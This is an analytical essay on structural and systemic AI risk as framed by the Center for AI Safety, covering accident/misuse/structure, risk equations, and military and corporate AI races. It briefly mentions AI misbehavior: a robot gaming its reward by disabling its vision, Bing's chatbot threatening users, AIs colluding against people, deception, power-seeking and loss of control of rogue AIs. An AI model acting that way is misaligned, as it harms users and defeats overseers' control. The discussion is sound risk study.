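# Systemic safety, the AI race and organizational risk in the Center for AI Safety's taxonomies

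## The structural view of AI risk and the research agendas before 2021

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of it is technical safety research, which studies the machine-learning system itself, for instance why a model fails on unfamiliar inputs, how it comes to pursue the wrong goal, or how an attacker can fool it. But some causes of harm can't be found by studying the model. A company may release a product early because a rival is about to, or run its model on computers that intruders can break into. Structural risk is risk that arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI, rather than from one faulty system or one ill-intentioned user.

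Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, has listed competition and institutions as sources of AI hazards since 2021, with changing co-authors. He now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that produced the best known of these lists. He wrote the first list for technical readers, who could reasonably have thought of competition and institutions as subjects for political scientists.

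### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, people who discussed AI policy commonly sorted the dangers into accidents and misuse. Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, thought this missed a lot. They proposed a third category, structure, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay for the national-security site Lawfare.

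In this scheme, an accident happens when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Misuse requires a person to act unethically, for example by making a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording) to disrupt a country's politics.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structural risk is nuclear deterrence, which rests on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to process sensor data, one state might be able to track submarines and missiles that its rival used to be able to hide. The rival would then have reason to fear that a first strike would disarm it. This would give it reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were entirely defensive. AI would have raised the chance of nuclear war even if no autonomous weapons were involved, every system worked as designed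 and nobody misused anything. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is. Their historical parallel is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments toward fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, though historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

Structural causes can lead to harm without malfunction or malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for them is to ask whose behavior would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse it is the malicious user, and for an accident it is usually an engineer who should have been more careful or competent. When the cause is structural, replacing any one person leaves the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may be more worth studying than whatever set the snow moving.

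Incentives also affect how people design machines. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

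The Uber crash is the stronger of the two examples because it actually happened. It also shows more clearly that the three categories overlap. The death was an accident in the ordinary sense, but it involved a decision for which particular people can be blamed, and commercial pressure helped produce that decision. The counterfactual test gives an awkward result too, since one stubborn manager might well have prevented this crash, though perhaps not the next one elsewhere in the industry. So "structural" works better as a question to ask about every case than as a category for some of them, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do call it a perspective that should complement the other two. Even so, the two-way split persisted after their essay. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post that draws mostly on their work, begins by observing that people still often talk about either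 accidents or misuse.

The structural view calls for different remedies. More and better engineers might have helped at Uber, but would have left the career and market pressures in place. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change those pressures for everyone at once. No authority can do this between countries, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat military AI as the hardest case. The Pentagon's Bob Work knew the accident risks of autonomous weapons well, but still expected the United States to build them if adversaries gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called on social scientists and historians to help with such problems, and on technical experts to explain what AI systems can do. The essay proposes no research program on structural risk for machine-learning researchers.

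### What the earlier agendas covered

The technical agenda that most later lists started from was about accidents only. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to give the field problems that people could begin experiments on at once. By accidents they meant harm that nobody intended and that comes from badly designed AI systems, and they illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

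- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because the shortest route to its task runs through it.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, so it switches off its own vision and finds none.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it cannot ask a human about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with mopping techniques and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
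- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts problems by where in the design process something went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer knows the right objective but finds it impractical to check often. Problems with exploration and distributional shift arise during learning, even when the objective is right. This scheme leaves out what happened before or around the design process, such as why a robot went on sale unfinished or the state of the network it connects to.

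The Uber crash fits the paper's broad description of an accident, in which a system designed for a task produces harmful and unexpected results, but it is much harder to classify under any of the five problems. The car had detected the victim in time, and its software had not exploited a loophole in its goal.

This narrow scope was deliberate and is hard to fault. Amodei and colleagues said that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but that they were writing about a different class of problem. They also thought that debate about superintelligent machines had become needlessly speculative. They do touch on economics when they remark that avoiding side effects is really a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, meaning harms to other people. But they consider only people who share an environment with one robot, and not rival robot makers who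 each have a reason to ship first.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the 2016 list of five problems a commonly cited taxonomy. It compares three of the problems with real cases that match their descriptions and looks for what such frameworks fail to address. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2016 list as a set of accidental problems and contrasts it with the wider scope of work by Hendrycks and his co-authors.

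Before 2021, the field of AI governance already had a research agenda on structural causes. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, named four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Two are durable totalitarianism, which AI could support through surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons, and war between great powers, whether intentional or the result of crises that move faster than humans can manage. The other two involve competition. Very capable systems might not share human values, and Dafoe thought this much more likely if laboratories and countries race, since safety measures probably take time and resources. Even if all of these were avoided, human values might erode as each actor repeatedly gave up some of what it cared about to keep up with the others.

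He regarded all four as negative externalities, like the broken vase, except that the people harmed may live in another country or another century. He wrote that the right institutions could radically reduce these risks and perhaps eliminate them, and that without such institutions perhaps only a technical miracle could do the same.

Dafoe also distinguished AI safety from AI governance, which matters for Hendrycks's later work. He wrote that safety deals with the technical questions of how people build AI, while governance deals with the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. A footnote adds that one can treat the two as exclusive and exhaustive categories. Under this division, structural causes fall outside technical safety by definition. Dafoe thought both kinds of work were necessary, but a machine-learning researcher who read his agenda beside *Concrete Problems* could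 easily have concluded that race dynamics were outside their field.

The main exception on the technical side was *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report that appeared in June 2020, by Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and David Krueger of the Mila institute in Montreal. It considered how technical research might lower the risk of human extinction, and sorted 29 research directions by the number of people and AI systems involved. Critch and Krueger (2020) observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk had assumed one human (or one united institution) giving instructions to one system.

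Critch and Krueger doubt that a situation with one powerful AI system and one owner could last. Once the system does what its owner wants, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The owner can make money by selling copies, and competitors will try to reproduce it. They call this the multiplicity thesis. They then ask whether people could manage the result by ordinary political means. As grounds for optimism they cite the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. As grounds for pessimism they cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and sent the stock market into a sudden plunge. They leave the question open and recommend, as a precaution, working out the technical problems that arise when many people have many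 systems before the world needs the answers.

Incentives enter their account of catastrophe in two places. The first is a scenario in which nobody is clearly responsible. Group A deploys a powerful but limited system. Group B then publishes an algorithm, and A's system learns about it and gains the one ability it lacked. Humans can no longer stop the system, which neither group built alone. Each group may have been following its local incentives, as countries do when they keep emitting carbon.

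They also describe "hazardous social conditions", which make disastrous deployments more likely but do not themselves end in disaster. The first on the list is unsafe development races. Two teams compete for the wealth or power that a strong system would bring, and each shifts effort away from safety to keep up, even though both know it matters. This makes them less likely to notice that a system is dangerous and leaves them less time to secure it against theft or accidental release. Dafoe had described races in much the same way, but this account is written for AI researchers and is followed by technical research directions.

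Twelve of those 29 directions concern one human and one system, while only four concern many of each. One of the four is to stop individual owners from modifying their systems in ways that would endanger everyone, for which Critch and Krueger suggest software obfuscation. Another is to find economic roles that competition would not push humans out of. They illustrate this with a story about a business owner who hands over more and more of her blog to a search-optimization firm, because her competitors have done so, until she no longer writes any of it.

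Critch and Krueger reviewed five technical agendas from 2014 to 2018 and found that four of them did not directly address systems that serve several stakeholders. The fifth had a section on law and ethics that might count. They had an interest in showing that their own report filled a gap, but the text of *Concrete Problems*, at least, supports their finding. Before 2021, structural risk had a name, a governance agenda and one long technical treatment that tied it to human extinction.

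### The authors, the Center and the texts

Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) described *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems after five years of hindsight. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written the 2016 paper. *Unsolved Problems* credits Critch and Krueger with discussing safety for multiple stakeholders, and it cites Dafoe's agenda when it says that policy and governance work is integral to safe deployment. Three of its four problem areas concern the model itself: whether it withstands attacks and unusual events (robustness), whether people can spot misuse or hidden functions (monitoring), and whether it pursues the right goals (alignment). Its own addition was to give machine-learning researchers problems to work on in the surroundings of AI systems, in a fourth area called External Safety.

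This list predates CAIS, which was founded in 2022, though people often attribute it to the center. Hendrycks and Steinhardt gave their affiliation as Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini as Google and Schulman as OpenAI. CAIS's stated mission is "to reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", which it pursues through research, advocacy and field-building, meaning the money, computing power and teaching that bring new people into AI safety. Hendrycks is its executive and research director, and Oliver Zhang is a co-founder. It became widely known in May 2023 for a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors and the heads of major AI companies signed.

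The Center for AI Safety received early funding from Open Philanthropy, whose *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022. Open Philanthropy had already supported Hendrycks through a fellowship when he wrote the 2021 paper.

The vocabulary changed more than once later in the series. A revision of the 2021 paper renamed External Safety as Systemic Safety. Hendrycks and co-authors wrote risk analyses in 2022, CAIS researchers published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* in 2023, and Hendrycks published a textbook in 2024.

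| Year | Text | Heading for causes outside the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | External Safety |
| 2022 | The same paper, revised | Systemic Safety |
| 2022 | Risk analyses by Hendrycks and co-authors | Systemic factors |
| 2023 | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | AI race; organizational risks |
| 2024 | Textbook by Hendrycks | AI race; organizational risks |

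"Systemic safety" is a research area that uses machine learning to reduce hazards in the wider context around AI systems. It has little in common with "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act, a legal term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

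## Systemic factors in the 2022 risk analyses

Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, and they limited their discussion of existential risk, the risk of a disaster that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. Hendrycks explained in 2022 that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion. He gave this explanation in "Pragmatic AI Safety", a series of posts that he and Thomas Woodside published on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. In the fifth post, they went through the 2021 problems again and gave the existential-risk case for each.

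### The Pragmatic AI Safety posts

Hendrycks and Woodside described systemic safety in this audience's terms. They introduced it as "using AI for furthering longtermist or EA goals", meaning the goals of effective altruists and of people who put great moral weight on the far future. They added that the work would also improve background conditions that contribute to AI risk. The reasons they gave for each project mostly concern the conditions surrounding AI, although the first half of their description, taken alone, would let the category include whatever one movement wanted to fund.

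The 2021 paper had proposed two projects in this area, which apply machine learning to computer security and to improving political leaders' decisions. Hendrycks and Woodside connected both to existential risk. Aligning a model, or getting it to pursue the right goals, achieves little if someone can then hack it. Software flaws could let powerful models spread, which they thought might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. A cyberattack on a power grid could help start a conflict between great powers, and such conflicts give states a reason to seek devastating new weapons. Better forecasting could prevent hasty releases by developers who wrongly believe a rival is further ahead.

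Dafoe had assigned this kind of race to governance. Hendrycks and Woodside offered a technical tool for one part of it, developers misjudging where their rivals stand, but the tool wouldn't help a developer whose rival really is ahead.

Hendrycks and Woodside also added a third project, cooperative AI, which tries to help AI systems escape situations that leave everybody worse off. They rated every project from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Cooperative AI got three dots for importance, more than the other two systemic projects, but one for tractability, fewer than either. A commenter questioned its three dots for neglectedness, since Google Scholar had reportedly indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. Hendrycks and Woodside listed their own objections to the project, including that AI systems good at cooperating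 may also be good at colluding against people.

Competition also comes up elsewhere in the post, including in the section on models that avoid gaining more power than they need. Hendrycks and Woodside counted work on such models as alignment research, but they expected it to struggle for largely non-technical reasons. They asked what military would want such a model without international coordination.

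Hendrycks and Woodside justified their interest in indirect causes with the study of complex systems, in which many parts interact and produce behavior that nobody can predict by examining the parts separately. They thought this described neural networks, the companies that run them and the AI research community. Safety researchers often ask how a project directly reduces a particular risk. Hendrycks and Woodside called the question well-intentioned but thought it left out too much. Avoiding cigarettes is a good way to avoid cancer, even though not every smoker gets cancer and smoking isn't always the cause when one does.

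They acknowledged a weakness in the analogy. Researchers can establish the harm of smoking by comparing large numbers of people, but they can't study the causes of human extinction this way, since nobody would survive the first case to observe it. Instead, they looked for factors that had repeatedly made other dangerous technologies safer. That seems a sensible place to start, but the evidence comes from industries that could investigate their accidents and try again.

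### Accidents in which nothing broke

Many of these factors come from safety engineering, particularly the work of Nancy Leveson of MIT's aeronautics department. The traditional way to explain an accident is to trace a chain of events back to a root cause. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson argued that new technology was changing how accidents happen. She wanted explanations that went beyond assigning blame and included social and organizational structures.

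Psych Safety's summary of *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* lists problems with explaining accidents as chains of events. Investigators have to choose where to stop tracing back, and usually choose somewhere convenient. Event chains work well when a component fails, but not when every component works as designed and the accident comes from how they interact. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," Leveson said in remarks printed in the trade magazine *Control*.

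Her alternative treats safety as a problem of control. The people who design and run a dangerous system put constraints on what it may do, such as a maximum pressure in a tank. Each level, from regulators down through management to operators, has to enforce the constraints on the level below and needs feedback on whether they still hold. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), an essay on her work, quotes her definition of accidents as the result of "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints" on behavior at each of these levels, during development as well as operation. Control can also weaken slowly as an organization adapts to its goals and pressures, until almost any small error leads to a major loss.

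The Uber crash of 2018 fits this account well. An investigator tracing a chain of events could reasonably stop at the engineers who had switched off the emergency brake. Under Leveson's model, the investigator would also ask why nobody above the engineers enforced the constraint that a car on a public road must be able to brake for a person, and what was supposed to maintain that constraint under commercial pressure.

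### The factors and the equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, put this way of thinking into a guide for machine-learning researchers. Mantas Mazeika was at the University of Illinois, and Hendrycks was still at Berkeley. They argued that anyone who demands a direct link between a project and a particular failure is assuming that causes run in a straight line. Researchers could also describe how their work bears on the conditions that contribute to many failures, which they called systemic factors:

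- safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs of a system's creators toward safety
- the cost of safety features, since designers include more of them when they are cheap
- design principles such as redundancy, layered defenses and separation of duties
- monitoring tools, because bad ones lead to alarm fatigue, in which operators start to ignore warnings
- inspection and preventive maintenance
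- the resources of the safety team, including whether there is one, how many people it has and how much computing power it gets
- the incentives in a field, for example whether people gain anything from safety work that does not make models more capable
- the awareness, prudence and wisdom of leaders
- productivity and competition pressures, which can lead teams to cut corners or ignore troubling signs
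- social pressures, rules and regulations

Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Leveson's judgment that safety culture is the most important factor to fix. Most of the ten items on the list describe conditions within a single organization, and only one is competition, which Dafoe had made central to his agenda. They give competition more attention when they sort risks by scope, classifying competitive pressure that leads a company to undervalue safety as an operational risk and an arms race as an institutional and societal one.

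To connect all this to technical research, they took an equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard term covers both the severity and the prevalence of a source of danger. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage. The first example is a leak at a chemical plant. The owner can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from towns, or reduce vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

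They then matched the four areas of safety research to the three terms.

| Research area | What the research is for | Term it reduces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Withstanding hazards such as attackers and unusual events | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Identifying hazards such as malicious use or hidden functions in a model | Exposure |
| Alignment | Making the model itself less hazardous | Hazard |
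| Systemic safety | Reducing system-level risks such as malicious applications and poor decision-making | All three |

Only systemic safety acts on every term. Technical readers have reason to take it seriously, because work on a model's surroundings can reduce the same quantities as work on the model itself.

Technical work can also influence the organization. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, software that flags unusual inputs or behavior. It directly reduces exposure, but they expect better detectors to also reduce alarm fatigue and make safety features and inspections cheaper, which would improve three of the ten factors. These effects are plausible, but the paper doesn't describe an organization where anyone has observed them.

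The 2022 analyses also don't put numbers into the equation. The following figures are invented to show what happens if one takes the multiplication literally. With a hazard of 0.2, an exposure of 0.5 and a vulnerability of 0.4, the product is 0.04. Suppose that pressure to release early raises each term by half, because developers skip checks that would have caught flaws, more people get the model sooner, and its defenses are less finished. The terms become 0.3, 0.75 and 0.6, and their product is 0.135, more than three times as much. To get back to 0.04 by reducing vulnerability alone, engineers would have to cut it from 0.6 to about 0.18, a reduction of 70 percent. So a moderate increase in all three terms can outweigh a large improvement in one.

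The threefold increase depends on the assumptions. If the pressure raised only one term by half, the product would be 0.06, and a perfect fix for vulnerability would bring the risk to zero however rushed the release was. The increase also comes entirely from multiplying the terms, but Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and say that the × "merely indicates interaction". If the terms were added instead, the total would rise by half, from 1.1 to 1.65. The equation supports the claim that a diffuse cause can do damage through several terms at once, but it doesn't measure how much.

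### Problems with the equation

The terms seem very hard to estimate for advanced AI. A chemical company can measure how toxic a substance is and count the people who live nearby, but nobody has a comparable measure for deception by a model that does not exist yet. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest weighting the risk from each hazard by its probability and adding up the results, but they offer no probabilities for the eight speculative hazards they discuss, which include weaponization, deception and power-seeking.

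They also give an extended version that divides the product by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, this ability might be zero, and the risk would be "limitlessly great". This is a fair way to say that irreversible disasters are different, but it fails as a tool for setting priorities because every hazard that people could not recover from gets the same infinite score, however unlikely.

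Hendrycks and Mazeika give a better measure for comparisons in the same paper, the number of "nines" of reliability. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each extra nine makes permanent failure ten times less likely. If catastrophes arrive at random at a steady rate, each extra nine also makes a civilization last ten times longer on average. If the invented figures above are probabilities of failure, release pressure lowers the system's reliability from about 1.4 nines to about 0.9.

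The terms also depend on one another. Release pressure, for example, moves all three together. Suppose half the companies in an industry work calmly, with the first set of invented values, and half work under pressure, with the second. An analyst who knew only the industry averages would multiply 0.25, 0.625 and 0.5 and get about 0.078. The true average risk is 0.0875, so the estimate would be about a tenth too low, and the error would grow under stronger pressure.

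Hendrycks and Mazeika partly answer this objection. They write that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent", since safety emerges from the whole system, and that research on monitoring and systemic safety takes account of this. They thus concede that the terms are not independent, but give no way to work out how they vary together. A commenter on the "Pragmatic AI Safety" posts had made a related complaint, that the series relied on lists of separate considerations to deal with a nonlinear system, and noted that epidemiologists do calculate with such systems.

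The equation also fits poorly with an argument in the posts. Hendrycks and Woodside advised the field to work on many factors at once because the factors multiply, so neglecting some undermines work on the others. This is right if the factors are conditions that must all hold for things to go well. But the terms of the risk equation are sources of danger, and if any one of them is close to zero, the others hardly matter. The case for spreading effort then depends on the difficulty of getting any single term that low, which seems a fair assumption for AI.

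The equation also doesn't show who could change a systemic factor. An engineer can reduce a model's vulnerability, but no one person sets the level of competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had centered their account of structural risk on whose behavior would have to change. Another commenter on the series asked who would enforce a safety culture when a company that adopted one would fall behind its rivals.

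Hendrycks and Mazeika describe what one group, researchers, can do about competitive pressure. Researchers can reduce what a hurried developer gives up by including safety features. They can build benchmarks that make safety a normal research topic, and have tested methods ready for a crisis, when decision-makers tend to use whatever ideas are available. They can also start early. A report for the US Department of Defense, which Hendrycks and Mazeika cite, estimated that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. These measures are useful, but they mostly help developers cope with competition and would do little to reduce it.

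Trying to change the pressure itself could also go wrong. In his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) kept the argument from complex systems and warned that interventions in them often have unintended side effects.

The 2022 paper ends with a questionnaire that researchers can fill in about their own work. Several questions are about whether a method improves safety more than it improves general abilities. Another is about whether it trades off strongly against abilities or economic value. Hendrycks and Mazeika comment that a strong tradeoff is evidence that the method is not viable without firm regulations to require it. They also mention that policy could reduce the danger of AI weapons, but add that this is outside the scope of their document.

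## The AI race as a source of catastrophic risk

Competition was one of ten items in the 2022 list of systemic factors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave it its own heading and sorted the ways AI could cause a catastrophe into four sources. All three authors were affiliated with the Center for AI Safety. They wrote for a wide audience and used short fictional stories, whereas most of their earlier work had addressed machine-learning researchers.

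| Source | What it covers | Kind of cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | People who use AI to cause harm on a large scale | Intentional |
| AI race | Competition that pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it | Environmental or structural |
| Organizational risks | Accidents that arise from complex AI systems and the organizations that build them | Accidental |
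| Rogue AIs | The difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than people | Internal |

They cite Roman Yampolskiy's "Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" for the labels in the last column. The paper comes from a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society.

In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues call all four categories of risk "proximate causes". The term fits a terrorist or a rogue system better than it fits competition, which causes harm only through what people, organizations or machines do. In one of their own examples, a company in a race saves money on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. That harm belongs in three of the four categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had avoided this difficulty by looking for structural causes in every case.

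The same difficulty affects the overview's boldest claim. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that people didn't cooperate to end AI races. These machine-learning researchers were telling the public that the greatest danger lay outside the model, but they gave no probabilities. If the claim covers every catastrophe to which competition contributed, it is plausible and hard to refute, since rivalry could hasten almost any AI disaster. If it covers only disasters in which nobody was malicious or careless and no machine escaped control, it needs much more support than they give.

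They describe competition at work between militaries, between companies and among AI systems themselves.

### The military race

The military argument is about speed. Sensors on a modern battlefield produce more information than commanders can absorb, so armies use AI to sort it. This speeds up decisions, and the other side has to match the pace. Eventually people can't follow events well enough to make good decisions, so they hand the decisions over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which officers on every side would prefer a world with less automation, but none trusts the others to hold back.

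Some early steps toward automated warfare have already happened. In 2020 an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In Libya the same year, a drone operating without human oversight probably attacked retreating forces, which would make it the first fully autonomous drone used in battle. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and there was talk that it might one day strike back automatically too. None of these is close to an automated decision to go to war, but they show that governments will delegate parts of the process.

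If several states automate retaliation, a single false alarm could start a war before anyone can intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, which Critch and Krueger had earlier used as a warning about interacting algorithms. The crash erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes, and the market soon recovered, but deaths from a mistaken missile launch would be irreversible.

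Hendrycks and colleagues use the historical example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty near Moscow on September 26, 1983, when the early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the report to be a false alarm and didn't pass it on. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a Soviet counterstrike would probably have followed if he had, and that an AI in control could have started a nuclear war. The case is good evidence that a skeptical person can stop a machine's error, but weaker evidence about what an automated system would have done, because that depends on its instructions. Its designers might have required confirmation from a second kind of sensor, for example. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the report if he had passed it on.

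The pressure to delegate also depends on whether a state could still retaliate after a first strike. A country whose submarines would survive gains little by answering within seconds. The pressure is strong when leaders fear that an attack would disarm them, a situation Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in 2019.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the disagreement about whether AI would make states fear a first strike. Some analysts worry, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did, that AI could expose hidden forces or make a leak-proof missile defense possible. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could thwart these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Others think espionage would soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unfounded fear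 of a first strike could make a government quick to shoot in a crisis, which seems right.

Several nuclear states have recently given assurances about human control of launch decisions, and a machine might decide more rationally than a frightened person. But the Soviet Union once built a "dead hand" system that partly automated nuclear launch, and a weaker state that is losing ground might find something similar attractive. Adversaries can also manipulate today's most advanced AI systems with carefully chosen inputs, which is alarming in a system that advises on nuclear war.

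Hendrycks and colleagues also describe some slower routes to war. Leaders who can attack without risking their own soldiers face less opposition at home. If AI-run cyberattacks conceal who launched them, victims may retaliate against the wrong country. And when a new technology changes quickly, each side may wrongly believe it would win. Rendall and colleagues make this last point more precisely, arguing that rivals can count planes and missiles but can't easily measure AI capability, and that the tests for it are often wrong.

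### Ten percent against ninety-nine percent

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that rational leaders might accept the risk of catastrophe even if they fully understood it. In their example, military leaders estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy brings a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could mean human extinction, while holding back brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war.

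Whether they would depends on how bad they think defeat is compared with extinction, and the overview gives no figure for that. The calculations that follow use its two percentages but aren't in it. Let the loss from extinction be 1 and the loss from defeat be *d*. Holding back has an expected loss of 0.99*d*, and arming has an expected loss of 0.10. Arming is the better choice when

0.99*d* > 0.10, or *d* > 0.101.

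So a leader arms once defeat seems more than about a tenth as bad as extinction.

This assumes that leaders minimize their expected loss, that their estimates are right, that holding back carries no risk of extinction, and that arming removes all risk of defeat. The last assumption favors arming. If arming only made the war an even contest, the expected loss from arming would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5*d*, and a leader would arm only when *d* was above about 0.185.

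Most citizens probably shouldn't consider defeat in war as bad as human extinction. Most people in defeated countries survive, while extinction would also kill everyone in neutral countries and prevent any later generations. But leaders make these decisions, and they can lose their power, their freedom or their lives if their country is defeated. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people often see their wars as struggles for survival. They also cite John F. Kennedy, who reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, although such a war might not have ended humanity.

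If both sides arm, and each program independently carries a 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one ends in extinction is

1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.19.

Each government accepted a 10 percent risk, and together they produced a 19 percent risk. The table gives one side's expected loss for *d* = 0.3, assuming that a war will happen, a side that arms alone always wins, a side that holds back alone loses 99 percent of the time, and equally matched sides have even chances.

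| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Arm | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Each side expects a smaller loss if it arms, whatever its rival does, so both arm. Each then expects a loss of 0.31, about twice what it would have faced if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back wouldn't be enough, since each side would gain by breaking its promise, but an agreement that both could verify and enforce could cut each side's expected loss roughly in half.

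The 19 percent figure also depends on the two risks being independent. If both countries train their systems with the same flawed method, both programs may fail in the same circumstances, and the combined risk falls toward 10 percent. If rivalry makes both sides hurry, or leads to a flash war, each program becomes more dangerous and the combined risk could rise well above 19 percent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. Those beliefs are that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. A rational rival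 that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to attack before the leader finished. So if the technology is decisive enough to justify the 99 percent, arming can't also remove the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues also object that at most one country can win the race, and it may not be the United States.

### The corporate race

Companies don't usually face destruction if they come second, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the pressure on them works in much the same way. A company that tests carefully releases later and loses customers to less careful rivals, so even a firm that wants to be cautious may have to keep up or lose its influence.

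*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites Microsoft's launch of its AI-powered Bing search engine in February 2023 as an example of the AI race. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, announced that a race was starting and the company would move fast. Within weeks, Bing's chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

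*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also cites older industrial disasters as examples of competitive pressure undermining safety. In the 1960s Ford was losing customers to imported cars, and it planned to design and build a new model, the Pinto, in only 25 months. It delivered the car ahead of schedule, with a fuel tank near the rear bumper that could explode in a collision. People died in the fires, and a jury found Ford liable. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and injuring up to half a million. The company had neglected maintenance and staff training as the plant's profits fell. The paper also mentions Boeing's 737 MAX, developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus.

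The Pinto is a good parallel because competition led Ford to hurry the car to market. Bhopal is a weaker one because the plant's owner was cutting costs as the plant made less money, and a monopoly with falling sales might have done the same. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that people often consider the disaster a consequence of competitive pressure. They chose all of these cases because they ended badly, so the list can't show how often competition leads to disaster. Their chapter on organizations includes disasters, such as Chernobyl, that happened with little competition.

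Competition can also reward safety if buyers can see it and will pay for it. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a favorite saying of Ford's president at the time, "Safety doesn't sell", but that is a claim about car buyers in one period. The stronger reason to worry about AI is that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product, whereas many of the Pinto's victims were Ford's customers. The Pinto's victims could also sue, but in the worst case an AI catastrophe would leave no courts to hear a claim.

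According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the race would continue after AI products went on sale. Companies that replaced workers with cheaper AI would outcompete those that didn't, as power looms outcompeted manual ones. Developers could also automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times faster than a person, might compress decades of progress into a few months. People might gradually hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understood how to run their own society. Critch and Krueger's story of the business owner who stops writing her own blog describes the same process on a small scale.

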